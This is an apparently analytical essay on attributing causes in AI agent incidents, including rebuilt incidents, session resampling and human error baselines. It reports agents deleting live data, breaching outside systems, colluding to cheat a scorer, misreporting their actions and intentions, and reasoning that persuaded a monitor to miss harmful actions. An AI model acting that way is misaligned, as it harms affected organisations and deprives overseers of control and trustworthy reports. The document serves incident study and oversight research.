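The experimenter decides whether the hazard is present, so the difference doesn't depend on comparing incidents that also differ in other ways.

In the Replit rebuild, a user reports that a search feature is broken. The project's README file states that the tests and the live site share a database, and the tests recreate one of its tables. An agent that runs them to check its work therefore wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, a copy without this hazard but otherwise identical, the tests create the table in a temporary database. After each session, a program checks whether the live records are still there. Agents built on current models wiped them in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

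In their summary of the original incident, Wang and colleagues mention commands that deleted the database, but they don't mention tests. The rebuild shows that sharing a database with the live site can cause this kind of loss, but SaaStr's data may have disappeared in a different way.

### What makes the comparison fair

A rebuild has to meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
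| Reachable hazard | Some way of acting causes the harm when the hazard is present | A reckless script and a model told to be reckless both cause it |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of acting causes the harm in the control | Reckless runs in the control end without harm |
| Minimal difference | The two copies differ only in the hazard | A program compares their files, tools and instructions |
| Natural path | Doing the task in an ordinary way leads to the hazard | A model from another company walks through the task |
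| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for missing details | A program and the reviewing model compare the rebuild with the report |

If the hazard is reachable, the harm cannot occur without it, and the copies differ only in the hazard, then the difference in their harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuild. Whether that estimate is informative about the original incident depends on the natural path and on how closely the rebuild matches the report.

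Wang and colleagues compare the two harm rates with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would concentrate the harm at least this heavily in the sessions with the hazard. With 15 sessions in each condition, that probability is 0.3% for seven harmful sessions against none, and 11% for three against none. They call a rebuild "supported" if the probability is below 5% after a correction for testing many rebuilds, "suggestive" if there was some harm but the probability was 5% or more, and "not reproduced" if there was no harm. Fifteen sessions without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

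The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because the second condition nearly guarantees the control's result. If nothing an agent does in the control can cause the harm, the control's harm rate will be close to zero, and any harm a model causes with the hazard present will appear to confirm the report. How often agents run into the hazard is more informative.

The test also can't show that the report named the right cause out of several. In the Replit rebuild, removing the agent's access to the live database would also have prevented the loss, and so would making the agent stop to ask permission. The access and the failure to ask are therefore but-for causes too, and whoever wrote the report chose which cause to blame.

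### How often the incidents repeated

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to write and review 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28 per rebuild. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, usually three times in each condition. Harm occurred in 18% of sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, the lowest rate, and 33% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the highest. It occurred in at most 1% of control sessions. The results supported the incident report in 32 rebuilds and were suggestive in 23. Another 51 rebuilds did not reproduce the harm, and two had no finished control.

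Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilds, a figure that includes later attempts at the 51 in which the five models caused no harm. The five models caused harm in 57 rebuilds, or 53%. Wang and colleagues then tried older and weaker models on the other 51, which repeated 23 of the incidents without any change to the rebuild. They reproduced another 16 by changing the remaining rebuilds, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a detail of the original product.

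The researchers made the same changes to the controls and ruled out changes that would add pressure or hints. But they kept making changes until a model caused the harm or they ran out of permitted changes, so the 89% doesn't measure how likely current agents are to repeat a reported incident.

Twelve rebuilds never reproduced the harm. Seven involved destructive commands, and the reports described the command but little of the session before it. In the other five, no model took the reported step. Two of those involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, and three involved agents that had left a test environment. A failed rebuild is weak evidence against a report, because the missing context may have caused the original agent's action.

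### Was it the model or its surroundings?

Differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explain only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 rebuilds, and none caused harm in 51 others. Investigators therefore have good reason to look at an agent's surroundings before they blame its model.

But the 2% partly reflects the choice of models. All five were current products, and the 23 incidents that only older or weaker models repeated suggest that a wider selection would have differed more. The average can also hide large differences between models in a single incident. In the Replit rebuild, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in six sessions or in 60 further repeats. GPT-5.6-sol caused none in three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of three. Since about half of all sessions ended in harm, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash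 must have caused nearly all of it. Changing the model could have prevented most of these losses, just as a separate test database did.

To find out why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues resampled 208 harmful sessions from the rebuilds. They returned to the moment before the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times. They repeated this after each of several edits, such as removing the user's request for the step, adding a warning to something the agent had read, or restating a rule. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm rate, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap, and a neutral note of the same length didn't have the same effect. This standard is strict because, with five tries per version, the intervals separate only if harm falls from five out of five to none.

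At least one edit met the criterion in 118 of the 208 sessions, and more than one did in 62. The most common causes in those 118 were that the task asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53). In 42 of the other 90 sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step even with a warning right before it, and 37 of those 42 involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another 14 were slips that the model rarely repeated, and the remaining 34 had no clear explanation.

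A log can show whether a warning was missing or the agent overlooked it, but the agent may also have read the information without connecting it with any danger. Wang and colleagues had a model read 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting.

Another experiment used the rebuilt incidents that models repeated most often, and harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Adding the relevant fact after each tool output reduced this to 58% to 82%. Also adding the consequence, for example that the tests would drop the live database, reduced it to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. A sentence buried in a README file is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood the risk.

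### How much depends on who rebuilds the incident

The most worrying result for anyone investigating a single incident is that two rebuilt versions of the same incident often disagreed on whether it repeated. Wang and colleagues had a different model rebuild 11 of the incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions. The new and old versions agreed in only six of the 11 cases, little better than a coin toss, although their overall harm rates were almost the same (11 of 30 sessions were harmful in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old).

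Some of this disagreement is probably chance, because each incident had only about three sessions. The rest presumably comes from details that the reports left open, so part of the 75% of variation between rebuilds may reflect how the builders filled those gaps rather than how the original incidents differed.

Seven rebuilds also lacked a control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, so some of the hazard's apparent effect could have come from other differences. The results had supported five of these seven rebuilds.

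Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests in a simple agent program they had written. Real products have their own instructions and tools, so the team also ran 10 rebuilds of destructive incidents in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions. In the simple program, the same models had caused harm in three and four of 30. The similar rates are encouraging, but all the harm in the products came from one of the rebuilt incidents, so the comparison tells us little about products in which agents fail more often.

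In the Replit rebuild, both products stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze, as SaaStr's user had wanted Replit's agent to do. The 2025 agent had a different model and instructions, so this doesn't show that it would have stopped if someone had rerun its session. Wang and colleagues usually can't run the original model because reports seldom name it. Their results are better evidence of whether an incident could happen now than of why it happened the first time.

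### Rebuilding part of the Hugging Face incident

Some incidents are too large to rebuild completely. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what the evaluation organization METR and the research group Redwood Research found in the agents' records. One agent decided that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used it to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often explained the attack as a way to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

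Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, in which agents began to coordinate. The attack itself relied on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that an offline copy can't reproduce. They ran 70 agents on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and made the task impossible for half of them by giving their decryption keys to other agents. One line of a configuration file listed a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When that line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Listing the board therefore led agents to post in this setting.

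In another version, a rule prohibited messages to other agents, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That version also included a sentence about scoring, which may have encouraged the agents to post. The reports of the incident don't mention such a sentence.

The rebuild differs from the incident in important ways. In the rebuild, no agent with a key opened the board, so the agents never cooperated. The board also already existed, and a file pointed to it, whereas in Greenblatt's account an agent created it. The models differed too. The main model in the real attack was an internal OpenAI model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

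The choice of model may have mattered a great deal. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that eight of its released models never attacked the simulated Hugging Face in its own simplified simulation of the attack. A version of Claude Opus that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack (get high scores in ways the developers didn't intend) did so in 38% of runs. Every model faced the same simulated environment, so the experiment suggests that training can determine whether an agent takes part in such an attack.

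### Anthropic's first diagnosis

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. Each model was trying to find a piece of secret information in a fictional network. Each had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

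Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic's main reasons were:

- The instructions gave the models a reason to think that every system they reached was part of the exercise.
- Such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target wasn't clear proof that it was real.
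- The newest of the three models stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

Anthropic based its view of what the models believed largely on their written reasoning. In its September reassessment, which also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that the models' conduct was misaligned. It found that they had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

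Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet, so the misconfiguration was a but-for cause under either diagnosis. The diagnoses differ on why the models behaved as they did once they were online. If a false belief explained their behavior, correcting the belief should have stopped them, and resampling made it possible to check this.

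### Evidence that changed the diagnosis

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which put malicious software on a public repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the session, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. In its reasoning during the session, the model clearly identified the output as real after 1% of its actions, described it as part of a simulation after 72%, and did not address whether it was real after 27%.

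These figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a question that nobody had asked during the session. But the model usually did take a position in its reasoning, so the cases where it took none can explain only a small part of the gap. A better objection is that the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may therefore come from Anthropic's instructions rather than from a bias in the model.

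The edited sessions are stronger evidence because every version still contained the false instructions. The table shows the main results for the three models that Anthropic examined closely.

| Model | Edit to the session | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | More likely to say so, but no clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A direct statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route |
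| Internal research model | None | Stopped within 10 turns in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | A fictional company name in place of the real one | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was real | Still acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
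| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target system that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, mostly just reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against it |

Anthropic used reruns to test Mythos 5 at the point just before it committed to its plan. Stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which its output described the system as real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, the same as before. A false belief about its situation therefore can't fully explain its conduct.

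The truth did affect what the model did, since it dropped its original plan when told directly. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Perhaps it would take the risk unless the evidence left almost no room for doubt, which would fit Anthropic's description of its conduct as reckless.

Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems the task covered. When three more turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40% of reruns. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue a course of action because it had already started it.

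The reruns also weakened the July argument that the newest model had behaved well. That model had stopped when it recognized a real company, and Anthropic had treated this outcome as typical, but the model did the same in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of 10 turns, it would stop within 200 turns about two times in three. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If the model's decisions are closely related, it might never stop.

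The important question for Opus 4.7 was whether it had permission, because it already recognized that the target was real but assumed that the organization was taking part in the exercise. Clear signs that access was prohibited made a large difference to its behavior, so better instructions would probably have prevented much of the harm.

The lack of a working way to end the task was probably a but-for cause of two other incidents. When Anthropic gave the internal model a way to end an impossible task without a penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

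### How much the resampling proves

Resampling keeps everything the model did before the chosen point, much as Waymo's NIEON model kept the car's speed. If Mythos 5 had already settled on a plan, a late edit may not show what would have happened with better information from the start. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that its edits and simulated tool outputs may not match the real environment. It used AI models to classify most of the results and couldn't check every classification by hand.

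Anthropic also ran similar tests from the beginning so that they wouldn't inherit the earlier session. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other Claude models. This is a much larger difference between models than one would expect from Wang and colleagues' 2%. But an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behavior, and the models caused harm only when their reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. They were right, so the percentages may not carry over to real systems.

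Anthropic also looked for causes in Mythos 5's training. It had left out some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't properly complete a task, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that split off midway through training and received a broader set of these exercises. In 12 simulated scenarios, that version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This comparison is close to the retraining experiment that OpenAI would have needed for GPT-4o. It suggests that more of these exercises would have helped, but Anthropic didn't find a single root cause and didn't rerun the original incident with the retrained model.

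Anthropic was investigating its own products and chose which edits to try. Its September diagnosis is somewhat more credible because it is less flattering to its models than the first. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, but does not appear to have published its findings yet.

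The closest thing to an outside check comes from a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. These repeated runs gave a rough estimate of how often this happened, about one run in five, before anyone built a simulation.

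Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 often claimed that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This supports Anthropic's finding that the model's statements about harm had little influence on its actions. Models from other companies had similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

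AISI (2026) treats the model's conduct as a contributing cause while tightening the security of its own tests. AISI isn't neutral, because the incident happened in its test environment, but unlike Anthropic it has no product to defend.

### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they were based only on what Claude said. In one of its later tests, an AI monitor that read the whole Mythos 5 session flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's repeated claim that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor, and it had also influenced Anthropic's first diagnosis.

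Questioning the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because its answers depend on how the question is asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Opus 4.7 said it had authorization in 75% of its answers. When then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the authorization didn't cover such a system. This was correct, but the question was leading, so the answer doesn't show what the model had assumed during the attack.

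Models' statements about what they would do are not much more reliable. In 225 of 300 answers, the internal research model said it wouldn't proceed if it knew the target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually after either arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan.

Agents can also misreport what they have done, as Replit's agent did after the deletion. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore an agent's explanation when they look for causes, and use the transcript only to establish what information the agent had received before it acted.

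Written reasoning can show that a model considered a danger. Early in its session, for example, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. Changing the evidence and watching what the model does is a more reliable way to find out whether that concern affected its decision, because the result doesn't depend on the model knowing or truthfully reporting its reasons. Anthropic, however, says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

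### A rerun without a human

Rebuilding and resampling can separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings, but neither replaces the AI with a person. This limit matters in one of Wang and colleagues' clearest results, where an agent reorganizes a folder whose files are stored online, so the computer holds only empty placeholders. The agent copies the placeholders and deletes the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code made this mistake in every session with the hazard and lost no files in their control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna made it in 28 of 30 repeats.

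The loss of the files clearly depended on the placeholders, but many people might have lost the files too, because the copies could pass the check the user had provided. The rebuild shows that these agents almost always cause the harm, but it doesn't show how often a human would, so the probability of causation could still have almost any value.

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that a human participant who went to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realized that the exercise had become real. This is plausible, since the model had even tried to obtain money to carry out its plan, but Anthropic offered no evidence from people in the same position. Wang and colleagues tested only AI models, but their rebuilds already have most of what a comparison with people would need, including the task, the files and a program that checks for harm.

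## What could stand in for the missing human outside driving?

After an outage in December 2025, Amazon argued that a person could have caused it just as an AI agent did. That may be true, but the company published nothing to show how often people cause such outages.

Engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let a coding agent called Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and wrote that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It also said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region.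 The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, includes an AI-generated explanation that describes a Kiro malfunction as "directly causing operational harm". Neither the entry nor Amazon's statement compares Kiro with engineers doing the same job.

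### "Could have" and "would have as often"

Amazon is probably right about the access controls. With narrower permissions, Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment, so the misconfiguration was a but-for cause. Kiro's decision was also a but-for cause if there was a way to make the changes that kept the system running.

Whether it mattered that an AI was in charge depends on what engineers with the same task and permissions would have done. Suppose Kiro would have deleted the environment every time. The probability of causation is then 99% if one engineer in 100 would have done the same, and 10% if 90 in 100 would have, even though a person "could" have caused the outage in both cases.

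Amazon added that it knew of no sign that using AI tools leads to more errors. It gave no figures, and a company that had never compared mistake rates with and without the tools could say the same.

The case against Kiro has a similar gap. A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable", but that doesn't show that engineers working by hand would have avoided them. Kiro's involvement, which Amazon called a coincidence, doesn't show it alone either. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. If agents made half of all changes, and their changes were as likely to cause outages as people's, they would be involved in about half of the outages.

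AWS could give engineers the original task in a copy of the system and count how many delete the environment, which would help explain this outage. It could also compare outages per change for Kiro and for engineers doing similar work by hand, which would test its general claim that AI tools don't make mistakes more common.

Either test requires deciding whether a colleague would have reviewed the imagined human's change. The Financial Times reported that engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes but didn't need it here. An engineer working alone with the same faulty permissions might also have deleted the environment, but a colleague who saw the plan might have objected. As with the speed of the Waymo car, the answer depends on how much of the AI's situation we assume the human shares.

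### Why driving is the easy case

The usual alternative to a robotaxi is a licensed driver making the same trip. Their brakes and tires obey the same physics, and miles are a reasonable measure of exposure for both. But a general-purpose agent can replace very different things, as Kiro's task shows.

| Alternative to the agent | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| An experienced engineer | Changes the running system in small steps, or first checks who depends on it |
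| A newcomer | Follows the written procedure, asks for help or makes the same mistake |
| Older software | Carries out only the steps that someone wrote into it |
| No attempt | The system keeps running and the original problem remains |

The last alternative is easy to overlook. People give agents work they would never have paid a developer to do. If such a job goes wrong, the harm would not have happened without the agent, even if every expert would have made the same mistake on it.

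Agents also work faster than people and in greater numbers, so agents with the same error rate per change as people can still cause more harm per week. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) cites figures showing that the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per author rose by 20% in a year, with help from AI, while incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* attributes these figures to a report by Cortex. Together, the two increases imply about 48% more incidents per author. The figures compare two years rather than people and agents, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

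The rate per change is better for judging whether an agent is more error-prone than a person, while the rate per week or per author is more useful for deciding whether to adopt agents.

### Putting people in rebuilt incidents

The most direct substitute for the missing human is a group of people doing the agent's task in a rebuilt incident. This would turn the substitution test from a matter of opinion into a measurement. A trial could work like this:

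1. Recruit people who might otherwise have done the job, such as developers who maintain live systems.
2. Give them the agent's instructions, files and tools, and a realistic deadline.
3. Place the rebuilt incident among several ordinary tasks in which nothing can go wrong.
4. Use the same program to check for harm after each human and agent session.
5. Use each person for only one incident, because someone who has just wiped a database will be more careful with the next.

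A few people should also do the task without the hazard, to check that the reconstruction works. A few are enough because a good control makes the harm impossible.

The number of participants depends on how different the two harm rates are. With *p* as the agent's rate and *q* as the human rate, a standard approximation for the number of sessions needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

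The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Agent's harm rate | Human harm rate | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 |
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,316 |

Agents caused harm in about half of the sessions in the Replit rebuild, so a trial with 55 developers could detect whether people cause harm half as often. Agent sessions are cheap, and running ten for each human session would reduce the number of developers needed to 27. Trials are practical for incidents that agents repeat often, but not for those they rarely repeat. Each incident would need more than one rebuild, since two rebuilds of the same report often gave different results.

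Guidance on comparing people with AI in ordinary tests is useful here, though it wasn't written for incidents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks AI developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they had, or to explain why there was no human comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions and tools, and proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is sensible for measuring general abilities but would be misleading for the Replit incident. Most adults couldn't fix the bug and might never run the tests, so they would look safer than software developers only because they couldn't do the job.

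Test conditions can change the result as much as the choice of people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about images. Online participants got 67% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds before learning the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat people under the first condition, but only six did under the second. Kang and colleagues also reviewed 101 reports introducing tests of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Rebuilding an incident involves similar choices, such as whether people can consult a colleague and how long they have to read the project's files.

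A harder problem is that participants know someone is watching. They may check every command because they suspect a trap, or take risks because the database isn't real. Another person's presence can also make people perform worse. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) cites a study in which people failed a driving test 1.29 times as often when another candidate was present.

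Incentives also affect error rates. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment by Zimolong in which 48 people ran a simulated factory and had to stop machines for maintenance in time. Participants who could earn money for good performance made fewer errors. A trial for software incidents could approximate the pressures of a real job more closely by paying people for finishing quickly and deducting money for lost data. The researchers could also describe it as a study of productivity and explain its purpose afterwards, subject to ethical approval.

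None of this would give participants the knowledge of someone who has worked on a system for years. They would be like contractors on their first day, so comparing them with an agent that has never seen the project is fair, but they can't stand in for the engineer the agent replaced.

### Estimating human error with HEART

When a trial isn't possible, an analyst can estimate *q* from research on other tasks. This is the purpose of human reliability analysis, which the nuclear industry has used for decades to predict how often people will make mistakes. One of its quicker methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1985. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, explain the procedure:

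1. The analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a basic probability of error.
2. From a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely, the analyst picks those that apply. Each has a maximum multiplier, *E*.
3. The analyst judges how strongly each condition applies, as a proportion *a* from 0 to 1.
4. The basic probability is multiplied by (*E* − 1) × *a* + 1 for each condition.

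To apply this to the AWS outage, suppose an engineer had Kiro's task and permissions. The closest task type is probably restoring a system or shifting it to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its basic error probability is 0.003. The table shows how two analysts might judge the conditions, using multipliers from Bell and Williams.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | First analyst | Second analyst |
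|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 17 | Doesn't apply: × 1 | Half applies: × 9 |
| Shortage of time | 11 | One-fifth applies: × 3 | Half applies: × 6 |
| Distraction | 4 | Half applies: × 2.5 | Half applies: × 2.5 |
| **Estimated chance of error** | | **2%** | **41%** |

If Kiro would always have deleted the environment, the probability of causation is about 98% with the first estimate and 59% with the second. Both analysts followed the method, but neither knows how rushed or experienced the imaginary engineer would have been.

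HEART has a better validation record than most such methods. Boring and colleagues describe a study by Barry Kirwan in which 30 analysts estimated error rates for 30 tasks. The real rates were known for nearly all the tasks, mostly from plant records and simulators. Ten of the analysts used HEART, and the others used one of two similar methods. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded value.

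An estimate within a factor of 10 of the true rate is still useful if people rarely make the mistake. If the estimate is 1%, the true rate is between 0.1% and 10%, so the probability of causation is at least 90% for an agent that always makes the mistake. But if the estimate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 100%, and the probability of causation for the same agent could be anywhere from zero to 97%. More than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of 10.

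In an earlier European exercise, 15 teams analyzed the same tasks at a nuclear plant. Their results often differed by orders of magnitude, partly because the teams broke the tasks down differently. Considerable differences remained even when the organizers specified which error to estimate. Most teams used methods other than HEART, but Bell and Holroyd warn that two HEART analysts can also reach very different results for the same task.

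The larger difficulty is that Kirwan's tasks involved practiced skills and rule-following, and excluded actions where people had to work out what to do from their own knowledge. Deleting and recreating an environment was a decision about how to solve a problem, so the validation results may not apply to it. The research behind HEART also has gaps. Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and found only 180 with usable data on the conditions that cause errors. They say nobody has systematically studied the conflict between short-term and long-term goals, such as choosing a quick fix over a proper repair. That conflict could well matter in software work.

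HEART is probably most useful for planning a trial, because it can help identify which conditions to vary. Time pressure and unfamiliarity would be good ones to start with.

### Counting failures per change

Rates from ordinary work avoid the problems of a staged trial, and public code repositories provide plenty of data. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with 2,275 accepted ones by people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

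CodeRabbit analyzed 470 pull requests and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found an average of 10.83 issues in pull requests with signs of AI authorship and 6.45 in the others. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing code, so it benefits from the finding. Its count includes formatting and naming problems that would never cause an outage, but logic errors were also 75% more common in the pull requests with signs of AI authorship.

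The two studies measure different things. A reviewer can find an issue and have it fixed before anyone accepts the change, whereas Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for bugs in changes that had already been accepted. In their wider data, projects rejected 2,135 of 9,428 pull requests by agents, or 23%. Their result therefore applies to agents' work that people had checked, and Kiro's change had no such check. They also found that people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-structured tasks, which may carry less risk than the work people kept for themselves.

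Both studies also looked only at pull requests, which leaves out much of what agents do. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared pull requests with commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history. Of the agents they compared, OpenAI's Codex had the most pull requests but was almost absent from commits, and Claude Code showed the reverse. Codex also appeared mainly to build features, while Claude Code appeared mainly to do maintenance. A bug rate based on pull requests may not hold for the agents and tasks it leaves out.

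It is also hard to tell which changes people made. Khosravani and Mockus combined several methods to identify 850,157 changes by Claude Code, but a search for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them. Some agents leave almost no trace, so the "human" group in these studies probably includes work by AI. Such mixing would make people and agents look more alike than they are, whichever group performs better.

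None of these studies counts outages. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that outages and other incidents rose in 2025, as AI coding became mainstream, but acknowledges that it can't tie every one of them to AI.

Companies have better records, but they still have to decide what counts as an AI failure. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about outages in its online store. A document prepared for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase beforehand, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that none of the incidents discussed involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A company would attribute this incident to the engineer if it classified incidents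 by who made the change, but to the tool if it counted every incident involving AI. It could avoid this choice by counting changes made on an AI's advice separately.

Outages are also rare, so comparing their rates takes a lot of data. If people caused one outage in every 10,000 changes and agents caused two, the formula above gives about 235,000 changes for each group. A company as large as Amazon might have that many, but smaller ones would have to pool their records. The changes would also have to be similar in difficulty, permissions and review. AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the December outage, so comparing Kiro's later changes with engineers' earlier ones would partly measure the effect of peer review.

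## How should an incident record state an uncertain cause?

After an outage like Amazon's, perhaps nobody will ever run the trial or publish the error rates that would show what an engineer would have done, but whoever keeps the record still has to write something about the cause. Drug safety specialists often face the same problem. When a patient gets a rash after taking a new antibiotic, nobody can observe the same patient in the same week without the antibiotic. Specialists have therefore developed standard ways to grade a single uncertain case.

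### Grading a suspected drug reaction

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the WHO's database of suspected drug reactions, use six categories for these reactions. Four depend mainly on the timing, other possible explanations and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug.

| WHO-UMC category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping the drug |
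|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs can't explain the event | The patient improves as expected, and the event returns on restarting if a restart is needed as proof |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | The patient improves as expected |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation | Not needed |

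The other two categories are for cases that assessors can't grade. "Conditional" means that they need more data or are still examining it. "Unassessable" means that the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can complete it. This distinction would be useful for AI incidents too, because a company can sometimes get more evidence by rerunning an agent months later, but other evidence is permanently lost.

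Assessors using the WHO-UMC system weigh these criteria by judgment. The Naranjo score, which researchers in Canada published in 1981, instead gives fixed points for the answers to ten questions, with zero for "unknown". The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for an AI incident.

| Naranjo question | Yes | No | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
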